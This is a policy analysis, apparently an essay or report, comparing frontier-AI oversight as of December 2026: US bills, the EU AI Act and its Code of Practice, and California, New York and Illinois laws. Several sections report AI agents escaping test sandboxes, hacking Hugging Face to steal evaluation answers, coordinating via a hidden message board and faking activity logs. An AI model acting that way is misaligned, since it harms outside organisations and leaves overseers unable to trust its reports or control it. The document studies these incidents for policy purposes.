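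Readers will also learn little from an accord audit unless they know how much the auditor saw. A firm that only interviews managers and reads documents can draw much weaker conclusions than one that inspects logs and tries to defeat the safeguards. The companies could fix this without a new law by publishing each auditor's name, access and conclusions, redacting details that would help attackers.

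Government testers also have a problem with independence. White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June. A private auditor would be much harder for the White House to silence, but the auditor's client could do it far more easily. Using both would probably be the strongest arrangement, because neither a company nor an administration could suppress an inconvenient finding alone. Results from both kinds of testing can currently stay secret.

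### One objection and three proposals

On the day Trump signed the accord, one senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The bill was brought up under a procedure that skips the vote if no senator objects, so we can infer little from its failure about how many senators supported it. The promise to audit remained voluntary, and no federal law required audits.

The proposals that followed are more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as they stood that week, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

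| | Is evaluation compulsory? | Can the government block a release? | Can it limit capability growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No; companies promise audits | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | It sets up federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Not among its main powers |
| MONITOR Act | In effect, since release needs approval | Yes; an advanced model cannot come out without approval | Not among its main powers |
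| SAFE AI Act | In effect, since government evaluators would work inside companies | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting, has gone through at least two versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the member introducing it. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. The revised version that Transformer compares with the other two bills comes from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

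That version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it risks repeating the main fault of the Fable order. Developers might not know in advance what would lead the government to block a model. It would still be an improvement in one respect, because Congress would have knowingly granted the power to block models, whereas in June the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover a chatbot.

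Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Trump disclaimed in Executive Order 14409. This would matter a good deal because test results are so often ambiguous. An ambiguous result can delay a release that needs approval, but it favors release when officials can block only models they have shown to be dangerous. But an approval system would also give officials more room for the favoritism that critics of the summer's informal restrictions had feared.

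The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, although it is still a discussion draft and has only one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Liability gives a company a reason to act on a worrying test result even if no regulator has noticed it, because ignoring it could later be expensive. But liability works poorly for the worst risks, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed tens of thousands of people.

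The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, making a scaling condition legally binding. These limits would apply to every American developer, so companies would have less reason to make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Chinese developers would not be bound, but CAISI's estimate in May that they lag by eight months suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

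Enforcing a limit on growth requires measuring it, and the uncertainty over whether Anthropic had crossed its double-speed threshold by July shows how hard that is. A legal limit would make such questions far more contentious, because billions of dollars could depend on a small difference in the estimate. The draft's two most ambitious provisions depend on each other, since evaluators inside the companies would at least see the private figures, which outsiders currently cannot.

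The SAFE AI Act brings nearly the whole evaluation-centered program back to Washington, combining tests, consequences and limits on scaling in one proposal. This is evidence that the idea survived 2025, but not that the program kept its force. Federal law still contains none of these measures, and the White House accord omits the two that would constrain a company most.

The bills are also short of time. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Trump, who praised self-policing in September, would have to sign any new law unless two-thirds of both houses overrode him. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028. Illinois already has a law that will require independent audits from 2028, and none of the three federal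 proposals would override stronger state laws.

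## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The European Union already has much of what the three bills would create in Washington. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to those models, fine the companies and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. The relocation verdict should therefore be strongest in Europe, but how strong depends on whether these rules contain anything like a scaling condition and whether the Commission uses its powers.

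### Which models count and what their developers owe

The strictest duties apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Such a risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power but has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts.

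The threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or take capabilities into account. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

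Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate each model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep the model and its hardware secure; and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties go well beyond anything the US government has imposed on AI developers in general, since Biden's order required only reports. But Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much, or what a developer must do when a test goes badly. The Code of Practice, a separate document, covers both.

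### The Code of Practice, from framework to model report

Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, turns the main ideas of the companies' own scaling policies into a common procedure. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

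Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first writes a framework that describes when it will run quick tests during a model's development, the risk levels it recognizes, the safeguards each level requires and when it expects its models to reach the next level. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The company must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident suggests that it isn't working.

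The company then works out which risks its model poses. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. The American testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking.

For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. This requirement closes a gap in Anthropic's first scaling policy, which left its higher levels mostly undefined. The company must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Like Karnofsky's buffer, the safety margin it must leave allows for the possibility that its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

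Suppose tests suggest that a new model falls just short of the tier at which it could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Because of the margin, the company may have to treat the model as having reached that tier. It would then add the safeguards listed in its framework, test whether attackers can get past them, and reassess the remaining risk.

The Code requires testers to try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators who don't depend on the company financially or managerially. They should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. The company may skip outside evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. It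 may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

Outside evaluators have stronger rights once a model is on sale. The company must give some of them free access, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by comparison, could have vetoed an outside review of its risk report.

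By the time it releases a model, the company must send the AI Office a model report. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong and how the company decided to go ahead. It includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so officials can check how the company interpreted the results. The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

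A company may redact the report it sends to the AI Office where national security law requires it, which could matter for American developers because the US government's hacking benchmark is classified. The public gets at most a summary. The AI Office may agree to receive the full report up to 15 business days after the model's release if it gets a shorter version first. Companies don't need the office's approval to release a model, so the Code is not a licensing system.

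### What a company must do if the risk is unacceptable

The Code does contain a scaling condition. Signers "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding.

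This condition is firmer in one respect than anything the three leading American developers now promise in their own policies, because it makes no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic accepted it for Europe by signing the Code, then in February 2026 dropped its own commitment to pause. The two positions are compatible as long as Anthropic considers its risks acceptable, but they would conflict if it found them unacceptable while a competitor was moving ahead quickly.

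However, the condition is only as strict as the company's own criteria. Each company defines its tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether a model meets the standard. The AI Office can read the reasoning and object to it, which nobody outside the companies could do under the Seoul commitments. But Williams and Freund's point about the incentive to understate risk still applies. A company can also revise its framework, as long as it records what it changed and why.

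The specific steps for an unacceptable risk are also weaker on development than the general rule is. They deal mostly with keeping a model off the market, and none requires a company to halt a training run, although a company that took the general rule seriously would have to.

The scaling condition also appears only in the voluntary Code. The Act itself requires companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. If a signer kept training a model that it had judged too dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that this violated the duty to mitigate risks. It would probably have a good case, with the company's own assessment as the main evidence. That gives companies another reason to avoid writing such an assessment.

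### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Code therefore reaches more leading developers than the White House accord does.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. The second objection had some merit, since the Act sets no explicit condition on scaling. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list of signatories either. A company that refuses to sign makes no promise under the code to stop when its own tests go badly, but Article 55 still applies to it if its model is on the European market and poses systemic risk.

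### The Commission's powers and staff

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only discuss compliance with companies. The European Commission still calls these technical dialogues its "first tool of choice", but it can now use formal powers when they fail.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a company complies; an incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine |
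| Get access to a model and evaluate it | To check compliance or investigate systemic risks; refusing access can bring a fine |
| Require measures to reduce a risk | After an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose a fine | If a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

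*Article 101* of the Act caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Companies have much better protection under the Act than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also settle a case by giving legal force to a company's own promises to reduce a systemic risk. That could make that company's scaling policy legally enforceable.

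The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, adds detailed procedures, including the technical means a company must use to give access to its model and how independent experts are selected to help evaluate it.

The Commission can use its power to withdraw a model when "necessary and appropriate," a standard that, like the American order, doesn't specify what test result would lead to a recall. Article 93 also doesn't list stopping a training run among its measures. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market, and a company could give that up and continue training.

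The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change these powers. The Commission's online edition of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, marks the package's changes, with none in the articles on classification, corrective measures or fines. Enforcement also began on the original date.

Staffing is a more serious limit. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But the lead drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They cited the UK AI Security Institute as the model for recruitment because it paid technical staff unusually well for a government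 body and sent recruiters to California.

The AI Office has a legal right of access to models that the UK institute lacks, but its team is small, while the UK institute has many skilled testers. Model reports will add to the AI Office's work, because officials have to check test results and samples to know whether a company's conclusions are sound. The scientific panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency can help, although most of the panel's members have other jobs.

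### The agents that broke out of their tests

The first real test of these powers arose from an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company said that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the hidden answers to the evaluation they were taking.

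OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A regulator can more easily call a breach negligent if the company had seen the problem weeks earlier.

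Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In both cases, the testing itself caused the harm. The policy program built on evaluations had treated tests mainly as a way to find dangers before a model could affect anyone outside the company.

The Act's incident-reporting duty was the first of these rules to come up in practice. Signers of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, although Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the law may not have required one. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report in a case known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office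 knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

At the end of August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies, according to legal writer Zhang Ying's Huxiu commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). If that figure is right, the safety unit has little more than one employee for each company it questioned.

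In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-outs. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests to leading developers concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

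On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, neither company was known to face a formal proceeding or a fine.

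### Whether the law covers a laboratory test

The companies have a serious legal defense, because the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, a separate article also puts such models outside the Act's scope.

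According to Zhang, the duties to evaluate, report and secure a model fall on a "provider", a company that places the model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time. A developer has no such duties for a model that has never left the laboratory, however dangerous the model is. On this reading, a company that tests an unreleased model carelessly may break other laws, but not the AI Act.

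People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support, since Article 55 covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That requirement would be odd if the Act did not apply to a model until its release.

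The European Commission's guidance also suggests that the Act can cover models used only inside a company. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) relies on recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, under which the exception for purely internal use doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats some internal uses as covered, such as processes essential to providing a product. A model that writes much of a company's commercial software might therefore fall under the rules before any customer can use it.

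These arguments are weaker for unreleased models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its definitions, and companies can reply that an unreleased model isn't yet a "general-purpose AI model". The plain wording favors the companies if a model exists only in the laboratory, and the Commission if it is already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, so its flagship Sol may already have been on the European market when it broke into Hugging Face. The other model's status is less clear.

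*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the OpenAI incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Maarten Herbosch sits on the Commission's scientific panel, so he has no obvious reason to minimize its powers. The EU has a poor early-warning system if the duty to report depends on which models were involved. Two identical break-outs could then have different legal consequences because one of the models went on sale a week earlier.

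The Code partly addresses the problem. Its signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted that they should manage risks throughout development as well as after release, so they can hardly claim that nobody expected them to run tests safely. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, and if the Act doesn't apply to an unreleased model, the Commission probably cannot punish a company for not following the Code.

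A win for the companies would most weaken the scaling condition, which depends on tests during training. If the law applies only from release, the Commission has to trust the companies with everything before then. A company could keep its strongest models in the laboratory for longer and use them to build their successors. Even a halt to releases for safety reasons, like Anthropic's in November, could leave the most capable models with the least European oversight if the companies' reading of the exemption is accepted.

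### How much of the program moved to Europe

The relocation verdict is right that binding rules arrived. Developers of the most capable models on the European market must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they signed the Code. They risk a fine if they refuse to give the regulator information or access. No government had these powers in force at the end of 2024, and the US government still has no equivalent powers over testing.

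The evidence that those rules have achieved anything is much weaker. In the first four months of enforcement, the AI Office used its power to demand information, but the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic had not publicly gone further. It is too early to call this a failure, because the Commission needs time to build a case that would survive in court, and companies may already have improved their tests in response to its questions. But no public evidence shows that the AI Office has used a model's test results to delay or restrict that model's release.

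Europe has only partly adopted the scaling condition. It is now in a document that a regulator uses to judge compliance, so it is harder for a company to drop quietly than a promise on its website. But American companies accepted it voluntarily, decide for themselves when it applies, and supply most of the evidence about whether they have met it. They also do much of their training outside Europe. The AI Office could check their conclusions by evaluating a model itself, which would teach it more than another round of written questions.

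A fine would be a considerable penalty and losing the European market a worse one, but neither would necessarily stop a company that believed it was close to a decisive lead. The US government might also support the company, since the US institute's 2025 mandate includes resisting foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. Any binding limit on a model trained and used only in the United States would have to come from American law.

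## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

By July 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress had passed none. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as many of them had promised to do in Seoul. How much of the program moved to the states depends on what those frameworks must contain and which models the laws cover.

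### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and maintain a kill switch. The final text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. It didn't specify what test result would make a risk unreasonable, so a court might have had to decide. Even so, this condition on release would have had the force of law, which no company's policy had in 2024.

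Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Eight members of Congress from California had written to him calling its concerns "hypothetical". Newsom himself objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection looks right in hindsight, but the law he signed a year later uses the same computing-power threshold.

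That law, SB 53, was Wiener's second attempt. It left out the kill switch and the condition on release, and lawmakers then weakened it further. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

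New York scaled back its RAISE Act in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the deployment ban.

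### What the three laws require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | The same | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each year's audit |
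| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and, for some provisions, the new office | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

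In California and Illinois, the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

The laws share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. One example is the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law. Under this version, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework from 2028. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to recognize a dangerous capability, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators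 took part. It must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

Most of the original program's parts appear in that list, but the company supplies nearly all the content. The Illinois text defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a biological weapon or a model that evades control. That is far smaller than the disasters Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. The law describes the harm to avoid but not what a model must be able to do before safeguards are due, so each company has to define its own capability thresholds.

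None of the three laws gives a state agency the power to test a model or makes release depend on a test result. The Illinois law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement is a little like a license, but a company whose model failed all of the company's own tests could still file the statement, pay the fee and release the model.

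### What changes when a framework is a legal duty

The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, whereas a company that breaks its own framework in California now risks a fine. If the framework promised to pause development when safeguards weren't ready, the attorney general could sue a company that carried on. The best argument that the states strengthened the program is that any conditions on scaling a company chooses to put in its framework are now legally enforceable.

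A company can also remove commitments from its framework. The Illinois text lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and a rule like the Illinois one would not have prevented that. The laws may even encourage vague commitments, since precise ones are easier to enforce. The fines are also small. A company comes under the main duties at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of that, while the EU can fine up to 3 percent.

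Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offer a more favorable way to judge these laws in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that policymakers know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, and that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need. Companies design and disclose their own practices, and officials check those disclosures. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

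Illinois partly fixed this. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the first state to require annual independent audits. Under the engrossed text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and reports any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

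These terms are much firmer than the White House accord's, because even an embarrassing audit would have to be made public in some form. But the developer makes the redactions, and even the attorney general would get only the redacted report on request. As under the accord, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules, not whether those rules are strict enough.

### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

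All of this applies only to frontier models, and the definition misses many of the best ones. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the state of the art.

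Later training counts toward whether the laws cover such a model. The Illinois text adds the computing power used for the original training run to that used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. California's law also counts later training, as the Carnegie Endowment explains, and New York's amended law follows the same template. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model. Using another 2 × 10^25 to improve it later would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the laws would cover the improved version.

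Anthropic's figure appears to use the same method. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the company clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. So Anthropic can't have kept its totals low by leaving out a stage the statutes count, and most of its 2026 models do fall outside the definition.

Anthropic probably remains covered. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan said "most", not all. One reply to the LessWrong post suggests that Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable lines, may well have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic must make the full set of disclosures for models that did. For models below the threshold, it need not publish a transparency report or report incidents. Under the Illinois law, it is only "encouraged" to report incidents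 with such models. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models anyway, but a law was meant to end the reliance on voluntary disclosure.

A rival that trained efficiently enough to keep every model under 10^26 operations would have no obligations under these laws, regardless of its revenue or how dangerous its models were. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold. Legislators could reasonably have expected that number to grow as companies built bigger data centers, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that better algorithms have helped keep it down.

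Anthropic now wants a lower training-compute threshold. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) as saying the company had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25, the figure the EU uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

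A lower compute threshold would help for a while. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's scaling policy, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, barely above the lower threshold. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

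California can't make either change quickly. The state's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). But only the legislature can make those updates, because lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions.

### Enforcement in California

The first alleged breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with unusually strong hacking skills, Fortune (2026) reported. The group argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied.

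So the first dispute under the law was over the meaning of a passage that OpenAI had written and could change. No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December.

The reporting duty failed a harder test in July, when Hugging Face was hacked. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators the company had chosen to let in.

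Snow may have been wrong. The Illinois text, which follows California's closely, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale the law defines, and the hack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skill, not one designed to provoke deception. A state could therefore have made a reasonable argument that it was owed a report.

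McCandlish instead said that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. But he also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so he was probably not speaking from direct knowledge of OpenAI's models. Under either explanation, California's early-warning system did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

Outsiders know little about ordinary compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state will publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Until then, the absence of known reports could mean that no reportable incidents have happened, that companies have reported incidents confidentially, or that they have failed to report them.

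OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, though he accepted that the rules might also be necessary. The risk to small competitors is slight if the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The proposal would close the most important gap that the hack exposed, because it would cover models before they go on sale.

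Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is defending his own bill, but the terms of the outside investigation support his view. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks before that period began. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A legally required annual audit would have given an outsider a reason to examine those safeguards beforehand, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack.

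California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate frontier AI, but not SB 53.

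Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

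The suit asks for money and for a court order to stop OpenAI from continuing such risky activities with its models. If a judge granted that order, California would be restricting how a company develops and tests its models, which SB 53 gives nobody the power to do. The order would also apply to models still in the laboratory, where the EU's authority is most in doubt. But the judge would have to decide after the event what counts as safe testing, much as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5's safeguards.

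### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried several times to block state AI laws, an approach called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to wrest control of AI regulation from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days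 after the order.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law that SB 53 could conflict with. The task force could argue that California is burdening trade between the states. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of the pork came from outside the state.

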